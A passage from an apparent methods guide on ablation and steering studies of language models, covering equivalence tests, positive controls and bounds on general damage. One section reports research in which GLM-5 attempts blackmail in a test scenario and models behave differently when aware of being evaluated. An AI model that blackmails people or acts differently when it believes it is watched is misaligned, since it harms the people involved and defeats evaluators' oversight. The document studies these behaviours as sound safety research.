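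How much the replacement value matters depends on the type of experiment. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the components behind individual predictions in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Replacing these components with zeros changed the prediction 81 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for averages and 75 percent for resampled values. When Oskin instead kept only these components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived 33 percent of the time with zeros, but only 5 percent with averages and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeroing the other components makes the prediction more likely to survive because most of what they contribute works against the predicted token. In this kind of experiment, an unchanged prediction may therefore result from the zeros and not from the components that the researcher kept.

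In the invented study, the researcher should run the removal twice, replacing the component's output first with zero and then with its average over ordinary prompts, and claim a negligible effect only if both results pass the equivalence test. Requiring both to pass does not raise the risk of a false claim, for the same reason that TOST needs no correction for its two tests.

### Confirming that the outcome can move

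A rate near 0 or 100 percent leaves little room for change. It also makes an equivalence test easier to pass, because fewer outcomes change and the standard error shrinks. Suppose the unmodified model gives up only 4 of its 400 answers and the removal prevents all four. The estimate is −1.0 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.8 to −0.2. This interval is well inside the 3-point margin, so the result passes the equivalence test even though the intervention has eliminated the behaviour.

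In Zhou's results, the unmodified model identified 27.0 percent of the unsafe buildings. Adding the fear direction raised this to 75.7 percent, and subtracting the direction lowered it to zero. The fall could not have exceeded 27.0 points, so the larger rise of 48.6 points does not show that adding the direction has a stronger effect than subtracting it.

In Huang's study, accuracy was at the floor on addition (0 percent) and near the ceiling on copying (99.5 percent). The correct word's average log-probability on copying was −0.83, or a probability of about 44 percent. If no other word came close, the correct word could lose more than half its probability and still be the model's answer. Huang therefore measured log-probability, which can rise or fall on both tasks.

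With this measure, Huang used half of the copying problems to find the five heads whose removal did the most harm, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, with an average effect of 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, with an average of 0.051. None of these sets had an effect as large as 0.412.

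The floor would have been most misleading when Huang asked whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct sum in addition by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. Accuracy on addition was already at the floor and could not fall, so anyone measuring only accuracy would have concluded that the heads play no part in addition. The effect on copying was 0.139 larger than the effect on addition. This difference was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly so (p = 0.078).

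Huang then reran the experiment once with 500 problems per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274. This removes the support for a special role in copying but does not show that the heads matter equally for both tasks, because Huang set no margin and ran no equivalence test. In DistilGPT2, however, heads chosen the same way had a clearly larger effect on copying (p = 0.001).

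An outcome also cannot change if the model always gives the same answer. When Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-7B whether its computation had changed, every usable answer was no, with or without an alteration. These answers separated altered from unaltered runs no better than chance, with a score of exactly 0.500. The model's stated confidence separated them better, with a score of 0.647. The null result therefore holds for the yes-or-no answers but not for everything the model reports.

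In the invented study, the unmodified model gives up 20 percent of its answers, so the rate can move much further than the 3-point margin in either direction. If the rate had been 1 percent, too low to fall by 3 points, the researcher could have raised it by using more persuasive objections or harder questions. Keeping only the prompts on which the model gives up its answer would be a mistake, because the starting rate would then be 100 percent and any disturbance could only lower it.

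The researcher could also measure the log-probabilities of two fixed replies, one that maintains the answer and one that abandons it. This measure would need its own equivalence margin. Zhou used a similar method, scoring the same three safety verdicts in every condition so that a change in wording could not be mistaken for a change in judgement.

Even when the outcome has room to change, the procedure may miss a real effect, so researchers also use positive controls. Oskin ran a simple check of this kind, keeping more and more components until the prediction survived 63 percentage points more often. In one other model, keeping more components made no difference, and Oskin treats results from that test as uninformative.

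### Changed wording and unchanged behaviour

*From Behavior to Mechanism* shows how far a delivery check can support a null result. In this study, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes answered a request with clarifying questions instead of carrying it out. The researcher found a direction associated with this behaviour and removed it at all 80 layers, so that later layers could not restore it. As a comparison, the researcher removed a random direction in the same way. The researcher ran the experiment twice, using a different set of 50 prompts each time.

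| Prompts | Clarifying questions, unmodified | With the fitted direction removed | With a random direction removed | Replies reworded by the random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 21 | 9 | 19 | 42 |
| Second 50 | 23 | 5 | 23 | 44 |

The rewording is good evidence that the random removal had an effect. The model always chose the most probable next token, so a rerun without any edit should have produced the same text. The main alternative explanation is that small rounding differences between runs changed a word and everything after it. A researcher can rule this out by running the unmodified model twice. Zhou, for example, ran it eight times and got the same verdict on all 65 buildings each time.

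The paper says that removing the random direction "changes nothing" about the rate of clarifying questions, but 50 prompts are too few to show this. In the first set, three replies lost a clarifying question and one gained one. The estimated effect is −4 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from about −10.5 to +2.5, so the data are still consistent with a fall of 10 points, nearly a quarter of the original rate.

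In the second set, no reply changed category. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would establish equivalence at any margin. An exact calculation avoids this. If the removal changed the category of 5.8 percent of replies, a sample of 50 would still contain no changes about 5 percent of the time, so the researcher cannot rule out an effect of nearly 6 points. To meet a 3-point margin, the researcher would need at least 99 prompts with no changes.

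The 42 reworded replies cannot make up for the small sample, because they measure a different outcome. A model can phrase a clarifying question in many ways, so its wording can change on almost every prompt while the behaviour changes on only a few prompts or none. The data do support the paper's main comparison. Removing the fitted direction lowered the rate by 24 points in the first set and 36 in the second, and removing the random direction clearly did much less.

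## How to use a positive control

Even when an edit is made as intended and the outcome has room to change, a study may be unable to detect an effect. The grader might miss the kind of change the edit causes, or the edit might affect only some of the prompts. Researchers can test the whole procedure at once with a positive control, an intervention they expect to change the outcome. If the study cannot detect the control's effect, its null results are only weak evidence that the edit has no effect.

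### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline on this problem that it shares with regulators in Europe and Japan. The guideline defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

If a trial finds a difference between two treatments, it was able to detect one. But if a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not detect its effect. Established antidepressants, for example, do not reliably outperform a placebo even in well-controlled trials.

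Researchers can resolve this with a three-arm trial, which compares the new drug, a placebo and a drug already known to work. If the known drug outperforms the placebo and the new one does not, the result counts against the new drug. The FDA guideline applies the same reasoning to trials meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect, which are the closest parallel to an ablation study with a null result. These trials should ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect.

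A trial without a third arm can sometimes rely on earlier trials of the same design, if those trials regularly detected effective drugs. This argument is weaker for ablation studies, because researchers often change the model, the prompts and the grader from one study to the next.

### Why a narrow interval is not enough

A confidence interval does not show whether the procedure works, and a faulty procedure can even make the interval narrower.

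Suppose that removing a direction lowers the rate of giving up by 12 points and changes the outcome on 16 percent of prompts. With 856 prompts, the 90 percent interval would run from about −14.1 to −9.9 points. If a bug makes the removal code run on only one prompt in ten, the estimate shrinks to −1.2 points. Only 1.6 percent of outcomes change, so the standard error also falls, from 1.3 to 0.43 points. The interval now runs from −1.9 to −0.5, well inside the 3-point margin, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that a large effect is negligible. Testing more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

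Researchers also have less reason to look for such faults when they hope to find no difference. The FDA guideline points out that mistakes that hide a difference work against researchers only if they want to find one. Noisy measurement is an exception, since it makes an equivalence test harder to pass.

### What to use as a control

| Kind of control | In the invented study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
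| A component with a known role | Remove a direction that earlier work linked to giving up in this model | The earlier finding may not hold for these prompts |
| An effect planted by training | Train a copy of the model to give up through a known direction, then remove that direction | The trained copy may work differently from the original |
| Replacement of the whole activation | Copy in activations from a run with no objection | The effect is often too large to miss |
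| A direction built to change the outcome | Use separate prompts to find a direction whose removal lowers the rate | The direction may not work on new prompts |

Whichever kind of control they choose, researchers should apply it at the same place in the model as the tested intervention, use the same code and prompts, and measure the same outcome. Any difference leaves part of the procedure untested. In the invented study, adding a sentence to the prompt lowered the rate of giving up by 9 points. This shows that the rate can fall and that the grader can detect the drop, but it cannot reveal a fault in the removal code, because adding a sentence doesn't run that code.

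In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and high prices. They found a direction for each of these three qualities, ablated it, and compared the model's ratings with human ratings or real prices. As a positive control, they checked that ablating the moral direction disrupted moral ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68.

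This control supports only null results about moral ratings. Cho and colleagues also report that ablation did not affect ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, but they had no control showing that an edit of this kind could change those ratings. The control for the economic direction failed, since ablating that direction did not consistently change ratings of price. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, because the ratings barely tracked real prices even before ablation. Whatever the reason, the experiment cannot show that the economic direction is unimportant.

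### How large the control's effect should be

A positive control that raises the rate of giving up from 20 to 80 percent has an effect of 60 percentage points. If a fault in the study hid nine-tenths of every effect, the researcher would still see 6 points from the control and conclude that the study works, but a 12-point effect of the tested direction would shrink to 1.2 points. Detecting a 60-point effect is therefore weak evidence that the study can detect a 3-point one.

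*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how researchers validate scientific discoveries, tests a procedure on simulated physics that infers a hidden quantity from the difference between what enters a process and what leaves it. When the researchers hid a charge of 1.2 per event, the procedure recovered 1.192. But it missed hidden charges equal to 2.5 and 5 percent of the input, because it ignores anything below 6 percent. A test with only the large charge would not have revealed this limit.

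Researchers can scale a control down by removing only part of its direction:

h′ = h − β(h · d) d

Here β ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is full removal. The effect may not be proportional to β, because the model may change its answer only when the edit is strong enough. The researcher should therefore try several values on pilot prompts. Applying a 60-point control to a random tenth of the prompts would also give an average effect of 6 points, but this mainly tests whether the sample is large enough, because the affected prompts still receive the full edit.

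A reasonable pass rule is the minimum effect test, which requires the control's 90 percent interval to lie wholly beyond the margin. For a control that lowers the rate, this means:

E + 1.645 SE < −M

For the control to have an 80 percent chance of passing, its true effect must exceed the margin by about 2.49 standard errors. If 12 percent of outcomes change across 856 prompts, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the control needs a true effect of about 6 points, twice the margin.

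Suppose the model gives up on 80 prompts only when the control is absent and on 25 only when it is present. The estimate is −6.4 points, with an interval from −8.4 to −4.5, so the control passes. With counts of 58 and 23, the interval would run from −5.8 to −2.4. The control would clearly have an effect, but it would fail the rule.

A control that lowers the rate does not show that the study could detect a rise. A researcher who wants to exclude changes in both directions should ideally have a control for each direction.

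Researchers should also choose their controls before they see the results. *SteerCheck* specified two in advance, one involving language and one involving toxic text, and correctly predicted that the language control would have the larger margin in each model. Three of the four tests passed, but none of those three still passed when the test's assumptions about randomization were slightly loosened.

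### A control that failed at one layer

The researchers in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also trained sparse autoencoders at two layers in each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labeled each feature with the token whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual frequency, immediately after the feature was active. To test whether the model uses a feature to predict its token, they subtracted the feature's contribution and measured how much the loss rose:

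S = (rise in loss for the labeled token − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error

A feature passed if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss for its token rose. Forty-five percent of the 405 features passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control features with similar activity but different labels.

The model may not use the other 55 percent of features to predict their tokens, or the test may have missed their effects. To find out which, the researchers built a positive control for each feature from the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the model's score for that feature's token fastest. Removing this direction should make the token harder to predict.

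| Layer | Controls detected | Controls with the wrong sign | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79 percent | 0 percent | 24 percent |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 54 percent |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7 percent | 93 percent | 42 percent |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55 percent | 19 percent | 58 percent |

A control has the wrong sign if removing it harms predictions of the token less than predictions elsewhere. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, this happened 93 percent of the time. The test could detect some effects there, since 42 percent of features passed, so the controls themselves probably failed. One possible reason is that removing a direction d, which subtracts (h · d) d from the activation h, lowers the token's score only when h · d is positive and raises it when h · d is negative.

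Because the control failed, the null results for the other 58 percent of features at that layer do not show whether the model uses those features. The evidence for the features that passed still holds, because the test detected their effects.

The null results at layer 8 of Pythia-160M are more credible, since the test detected every control there. But the researchers built the controls to have strong effects and did not scale them down, so the test could still have missed weaker effects of the features. The results also depended on the type of intervention. Of the 222 features that failed the removal test, 100 passed when the researchers added them where they were normally inactive. The addition test had no matched controls, so some of those passes may reflect general disturbance to the model.

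The researchers relied on the positive controls only at layers where fewer than 10 percent of them had the wrong sign. That left the two layers in Pythia-160M, where the test detected 90 percent of the controls. But they used S to judge both whether a control was valid and whether the test had detected it. If the test failed at a layer, S would be low, so the controls would look invalid and the researchers would discard the layer where it failed. They acknowledge that the detection rate depends on this choice.

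A better check would use a different measure, such as whether removing the direction lowers the token's score on separate text. The researchers also calculated the gradients on the same text they used for the test, which may have made the controls easier to detect.

They handled another failed control well. They were testing a tool that tracks when a model's written reasoning moves to a new interpretation of a problem. As a positive control, they joined two independent solutions, so the text contained a real restart. The tool scored 0.39 at separating these texts from ordinary reasoning, where 0.5 is chance. They blamed the small model used to run the tool and reported that the other comparisons were uninformative.

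### A control that could hardly fail

*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studies models that steer a robot to follow a person. When a bump turns the robot, a probe can often decode which way it turned from the activations at the decision position, where the model chooses its next move. The team wanted to know whether the model uses this information.

They re-rendered each scene with the rotation reversed and copied activations from the reversed run into the original. If D is how much reversing the rotation changes the robot's turn, and Δ is how much copying the activations changes it, the share of the effect that the copied activations carry is:

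M = Σ sign(D) Δ / Σ |D|

The sums run over all the rotations. The table gives M for three models in one set of simulated buildings, at the layer where the probe's accuracy was farthest from chance.

| Activations copied | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions from the current image onwards | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Whole activation at the decision position | 0.239 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
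| Only the direction that the probe reads | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The official positive control copied all the positions, which was almost guaranteed to give a result near 1.00. Activations before the current image are identical in the two runs, so copying all the others recreates the reversed run from that layer onwards. This control is a useful check on the copying code, but it does not show that an edit to a single direction could have an effect.

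Copying the whole activation at the decision position is a better comparison, because that activation includes the probe's direction. In Uni-NaVid, the whole activation carries 24 percent of the effect and the direction only 0.2 percent, so the direction accounts for very little of the position's contribution. In the other two models, the whole activation carries only 1 to 2 percent at this layer, so the direction was almost certain to show no effect, which the official control does not reveal. The evidence is stronger at the final layer, where the whole activation carries at least 73 percent of the effect in all three models and the direction less than 2 percent.

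In a separate steering experiment, Zlotnikov and colleagues used a more demanding control. At the same position, they added a direction that encodes where the followed person is. This detectably changed the turn in six of nine combinations of model and buildings, and they correctly state that the other three, where the control failed, "give no reading". However, their pass rule was lenient because the interval only had to exclude zero. For OmTrackVLA, one control passed with an effect of 0.0054 standard deviations of the model's normal turns. This shows that the measurements were precise, but not that an edit at this position can change the turn by an amount that matters.

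### No detections in 400 trials

In 2026 Lindsey reported that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could sometimes detect a concept artificially added to their activations. To succeed, a model had to remain coherent, and it had to report noticing something and name the concept before its own text could give the concept away. At the best layer and strength, the models succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. Another researcher tried to replicate this on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, and found no successes in 400 trials.

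If the true success rate is p, the probability of 400 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75 percent

This bound applies to the average over 20 combinations of concept, strength and prompt, with 20 trials each. For any single combination, the bound is 14 percent. Many trials also had little chance of success because the model wrote nonsense when the added concept was too strong. This began at a strength of about 11 for one concept and lower for the other, so at most the 160 trials at strengths 5 and 10 were below that point. For those trials alone, the bound is 1.9 percent. The researcher tested only two concepts, and more trials with the same two would not show how the model responds to others.

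The researcher also ran 80 trials with no added concept, and the model never falsely reported one. A model that always answered no would give the same result. The strongest edits came closest to a positive control. They made the model repeat words related to the concept, which shows that the edit reached the model and carried the right concept. But these replies were incoherent and could not count as successes, so the experiment never showed that the set-up could produce a success and recognize it.

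The researcher could have checked the grader, another language model, by giving it written replies that met all four criteria. The researcher could have checked the rest of the procedure by training a copy of Llama to report added concepts and testing it with the same code. The researcher names two technical explanations for the null result: the reduced numerical precision of the model's weights and differences in the code that adds the concept. Both would be less likely if the trained copy had succeeded under the same conditions.

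The researcher tentatively concluded that this ability is not a general property of large models trained as assistants. The result is good evidence against a 20 percent success rate under the tested conditions, but it does not show whether the model or the set-up caused the null result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends concluding only "not established" from a negative result, and only for the intervention, site, outcome and strength tested. If the researcher had set a margin in advance and the positive control had passed, they could have claimed a bounded absence under those conditions.

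### Raising the dose until the control works

A null result may mean only that the edit was too weak, so researchers often try several strengths. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), adding a probe's direction had no effect at any strength in some settings, and neither did adding random directions of matched size. Flat results like these make it less likely that the edit was just slightly too weak. But a hook in the wrong place could also give flat results for every direction, so the study needs a positive control, a direction that does change the outcome over the same range of strengths.

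Another approach is to raise the dose until the positive control works. Cho and colleagues first tried ordinary ablation, but it did not reliably disrupt the ratings that it should have. They therefore doubled the amount they subtracted in all their remaining experiments:

h′ = h − 2(h · d) d

Researchers can use the positive control to choose an intervention strength before they see what the tested intervention does. They should choose it on pilot prompts and test the control again in the main study, since trying several strengths gives the control several chances to pass by luck. They must also use the chosen strength for the tested intervention, because a control that works only at double strength cannot support a null result at ordinary strength.

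A higher dose can also change what the experiment tests. Doubling the subtraction reverses the sign of the activation's component along d, so a component of 9 becomes −9 instead of 0. A change in the model's ratings may then come from spoofing rather than from the loss of information.

Strong edits can damage the model in general, and a control that passes for that reason does not show that the study can detect a specific effect. If the control works only at edit strengths that garble the model's replies, the researcher needs a different control, a more sensitive outcome or another place to intervene.

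## How to bound general damage to the model

Damage to the model can distort the result of an intervention study in either direction. In the invented study, garbled replies could hide a real fall in how often the model gives up its answer if the grader counted them as giving up. If the grader counted only replies that endorse the user's wrong answer, a model that wrote nonsense would never be counted as giving up, and removing the direction would look like a success.

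In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf added the persona direction to a model at increasing strengths and counted a reply as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Beyond a certain strength, the measured rate of misalignment fell because the model was writing fewer coherent replies. At the first strength past that point, 87 percent of the coherent replies were misaligned.

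An edit that never ran would pass every test for damage, so an undamaged model does not prove that an edit was strong enough. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that side effects generally grow with an edit's intended effect, so a researcher would also expect low damage from an edit that is too weak. A limit on damage therefore cannot replace a delivery check or a positive control.

### What each measure of damage misses

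The measure of general damage that takes the least compute is the loss on ordinary text, such as news articles. Many papers convert it to perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Loss responds to small changes, but it is an average over all tokens, so better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others.

Researchers can avoid this cancellation by measuring how far the edited model's predictions diverge from the original's. At each position in a text, the divergence is:

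D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the unedited and edited models assign to w as the next token, and the sum is over all tokens. D is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so changes at different positions cannot offset each other. But D does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, such as a new preference for "large" over "big".

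Unrelated benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but gains and losses on different questions can cancel out. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on the same questions. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression turned 17 percent of the answers from right to wrong and another 17 percent from wrong to right. Singh therefore recommends reporting both the change in accuracy and the share of outcomes that changed.

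Benchmark scores also depend on how researchers extract the answer from a model's text. When Singh changed only the extraction rule, one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 23 to 57 percent. In *Angular Steering* (2025), a steered model often solved arithmetic problems correctly, but its measured accuracy fluctuated because the scoring was sensitive to the answer's format. An edit that changes only formatting can therefore look as if it destroyed an ability.

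Coherence ratings detect garbled text but not lost knowledge, because a fluent reply can be wrong. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 when researchers steered a model towards various traits, compared with about 88 when they prompted it to show those traits.

The measures can also give conflicting results. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), steering Qwen2.5-7B made its text less coherent but hardly changed its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy probably held up partly because a model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single token, which leaves little room for incoherence. Perplexity reflected the loss of coherence only partly.

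*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, where MMLU was the most sensitive of three benchmarks. One method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points when used to increase honesty, because it also steered neutral text that needed no correction. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when used to increase compassion.

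A single measure is weak evidence that an edit is harmless. In older work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a range of steering strengths that did not significantly affect the model's capabilities, using MMLU accuracy as a proxy. At those strengths, the model's writing could have got worse without changing its MMLU accuracy.

Researchers also cannot easily predict which abilities an edit will harm, so using several kinds of measure is safer. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends choosing such secondary measures before the experiment and reporting their results even when they are unfavourable.

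Researchers should also look for damage on the prompts used in the main study. In the invented study, activations extend 9 units along the direction on prompts with an objection but only 2 on ordinary text, so removing the direction is a much larger edit on the prompts with an objection. The grader can count garbled replies separately. If none of 856 replies is garbled, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of garbled replies is below 0.35 percent, so garbled text could change the rate of giving up by at most 0.35 percentage points.

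### A one-sided test for damage

Many papers report that an edit caused "no significant drop" on a benchmark, which repeats the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Researchers instead need to show that any loss is smaller than an allowance they set in advance. A gain is not damage, so they need only one one-sided test. If E is now the change in the benchmark score and A is the allowance, the edit passes when:

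E − 1.645 SE > −A

Suppose the researcher in the invented study tests the edit on 2,000 unrelated questions. With the direction removed, the model loses 56 correct answers and gains 44. Accuracy changes by −0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. The lower limit is −0.6 − 1.645 × 0.5, or −1.42 points, which is within an allowed loss of 2 points.

The table shows the same loss with different numbers of questions.

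| Questions | Standard error | Significant drop? | Lower limit | Inside a 2-point allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.58 | No | −3.20 | No |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | No | −1.42 | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.16 | Yes | −0.86 | Yes |

A researcher who tests the edited model on 200 questions could report no significant drop even though the data are consistent with a loss of 3 points. If the researcher used 20,000 questions, they would have to report a significant drop, even though the larger test gives stronger evidence that the damage is small.

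Singh's sample-size tables are useful here. They are too optimistic for a two-sided equivalence test, but they are correct for a one-sided test, which can fail in only one direction. If p is the share of questions whose outcome changes and L is the true loss, a study needs this many questions for 80 percent power:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² p / (A − L)²

Singh's tables assume that the edit causes no true loss (L = 0). Compression typically changes 14 percent of outcomes on MMLU, and at that rate a 2-point allowance requires 2,164 questions and a 1-point allowance requires 8,656. If the edit actually lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, the 2-point allowance requires about 4,400. Researchers should usually plan for some loss, because most edits do some damage.

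These numbers are for paired comparisons. With the formula for independent groups, the 2-point allowance would appear to need 7,727 questions instead of 2,164. An ablation may change more or fewer outcomes than compression does, so the researcher should measure p in a pilot.

Published comparisons are often too small to be conclusive. In 71 percent of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the data could show neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

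As with TOST, a researcher who requires an edit to pass on every benchmark needs no correction for multiple tests, but the edit is less likely to pass overall. An edit with an 80 percent chance of passing each of three independent tests has a 51 percent chance of passing all three.

### How much damage to allow

A developer who plans to release an edited model should base the limit on general damage on what users would lose. In an ablation study, damage matters mainly because it can change the main outcome, so the limit should depend on the equivalence margin for that outcome.

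To estimate how general damage affects the rate of giving up, the researcher can apply random edits of several strengths and measure two things for each edit: the damage, meaning the loss of performance on unrelated questions, and the change in the rate of giving up. If the rate moves by up to 0.5 points in either direction for each point of damage, then allowing 2 points of damage means that damage alone could shift the rate by up to 1 point.

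A 1-point shift from general damage is a third of the 3-point margin in the invented study. A total change of −2.5 points would be inside the margin, but it could combine a direct effect of −3.5 with a shift of +1 from damage. To claim that the direct effect is smaller than 3 points, the researcher must show that the total effect is smaller than 2, which raises the number of prompts needed from 856 to about 1,930.

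The combined procedure still has an error rate of at most 5 percent. If the direct effect is 3 points or more, then either the total effect is at least 2 points or the damage exceeds its allowance. To make a false claim, the researcher would have to reject whichever of these is true. This argument requires the researcher to set the allowance in advance. Using the observed limit of 1.42 points instead would shrink the correction to 0.71 points, but could raise the error rate to 10 percent.

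With a stricter allowance, the main study needs fewer prompts but the damage test needs more benchmark questions. With a 1-point allowance, the spurious shift is at most 0.5 points, so the total effect must be within 2.5 points and the main study needs about 1,230 prompts. But if the true loss is 0.6 points and 5 percent of outcomes change, the damage test needs about 19,300 questions instead of 1,580.

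The estimate of 0.5 points could also be too low. Some random edits may raise the rate of giving up and others may lower it, and these shifts would cancel in an average, so the researcher should record the size of each shift regardless of its direction. Severe damage may have a disproportionately large effect, so some of the random edits should do about as much damage as the allowance permits.

### Shifts without obvious damage

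An unrelated edit can change a behaviour even when the model seems undamaged. In *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute on the open-weight model GLM-5. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would attempt blackmail in a test scenario if they suppressed its awareness of being tested. For comparison, they built a steering vector from two sentences that differed only in whether a book was on the bottom or top shelf.

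The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness of testing. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, but when steered towards the top shelf, the model never resorted to blackmail and often said it was being tested. The researchers also ran mathematics and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering had not seriously degraded the model. A bound on general damage would not have ruled out these changes in the model's behavior, so researchers have to measure them with control edits.

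The institute's researchers were replicating a method that Anthropic uses in safety assessments. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, which sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. To attribute such an increase to reduced awareness, readers need to know how much unrelated vectors change the same rate. They also need this comparison if the rate does not change, because a side effect of the vector could have offset the effect of reduced awareness.

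In a more recent assessment, for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator instead read text descriptions of the model's activations to look for differences between what the model represents and what it writes. This analysis includes no comparison of steering with random directions.

### Matching a random edit

A matched random control should use the same operation as the tested edit, at the same layers and token positions. If the tested edit removes four directions, the control should also remove four. The control should also change the activations by a similar amount.

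Matching the size is simple when the edit adds a vector, because the researcher can give the control vector the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding a vector associated with analogies to Gemma-2-9B-IT raised the main score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at 3.22. Edits of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the spread of a model's activations to estimate which directions do the most damage when changed.

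Removal is harder to match. An activation h usually extends only a short distance along a random direction r. If the activation has n dimensions, the average squared distance is:

E[(h · r)²] = |h|² / n

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an activation 100 units long extends only about 1.6 units along a typical random direction. In the invented study, it extends 9 units along the tested direction. Removing a random direction would therefore change the activation less than a fifth as much as removing the tested one, so it would be a poor guide to the general disturbance caused by the tested removal.

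The researcher can search for arbitrary directions along which the activations extend about 9 units. Another option is to move the activation the same distance along a random direction:

h′ = h − (h · d) r

This control matches the size of the edit, but it usually pushes the activation to an unusual position along r instead of removing anything. Neither control is ideal, so a researcher can use both.

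Researchers should not tune a random control to produce an effect. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steered a model successfully at a fixed strength. When a trained procedure adjusted the strength to the context, random directions or single neurons were competitive with purpose-built directions on six of 11 tasks. This adjustment gives the control information about the task, so the control is no longer arbitrary.

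Repeated random edits, like Huang's 1,000 random sets of attention heads, show how much the effects of arbitrary edits vary. Suppose removing each of 20 random directions changes the rate of giving up, and the estimated changes have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and a standard error of 1 point each. The true changes then have a standard deviation of about √(1.4² − 1²), or 1 point. An arbitrary direction could therefore move the outcome by 2 points, even if the first one the researcher tried had no effect.

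### Shuffled labels and other tasks' circuits

Random directions may be too different from a fitted direction to show what the fitting procedure contributes. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh tested whether models use a hint when they explain their answers. Each question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 points, but the model's explanations almost never mentioned the expert.

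Eftekharizadeh found a direction that encoded which option the expert had chosen. Removing it shifted the model's predictions at the start of its explanation towards those it would make if the expert had chosen a different option. The shift was 0.28 percent as large as the effect of changing the hint, but clearly larger than the effect of random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations. With only this control, the researcher might have concluded that the explanation depends on the hint.

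Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions with the same procedure after shuffling the labels that recorded the expert's choice. Edits of similar size along these directions reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the original effect. The preset rule required a control to reproduce less than half of the effect, so the original result failed.

This control may be too strict. The shuffled directions still come from activation differences that the hint caused, so removing a shuffled direction may also remove some information about the hint. Shuffling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared. Eftekharizadeh describes the control as a stress test. The result shows that most of the effect does not depend on correct labels, but the explanation could still depend on the hint.

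The study also shows why researchers should measure the size of each edit. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activation's value along the hint direction had a larger effect than doing the same along the shuffled-label or random control direction, and the result met the study's criterion. All the directions had length one, but the hint edit was about three times as large as the shuffled-label edit and 12 times as large as the random one. This difference in size could explain the larger effect.

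A control can also come from another task. Li and Subramani studied circuits, which are sets of components that a model relies on for a task. For each of six tasks in five models, they removed the task's circuit and compared the effect with that of removing a random set of other components with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. Matching the types matters because MLP blocks made up about 4 percent of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41 percent of a circuit.

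For most tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of components. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits contained many components that every task needs, so removing them caused general damage that the random control did not reveal.

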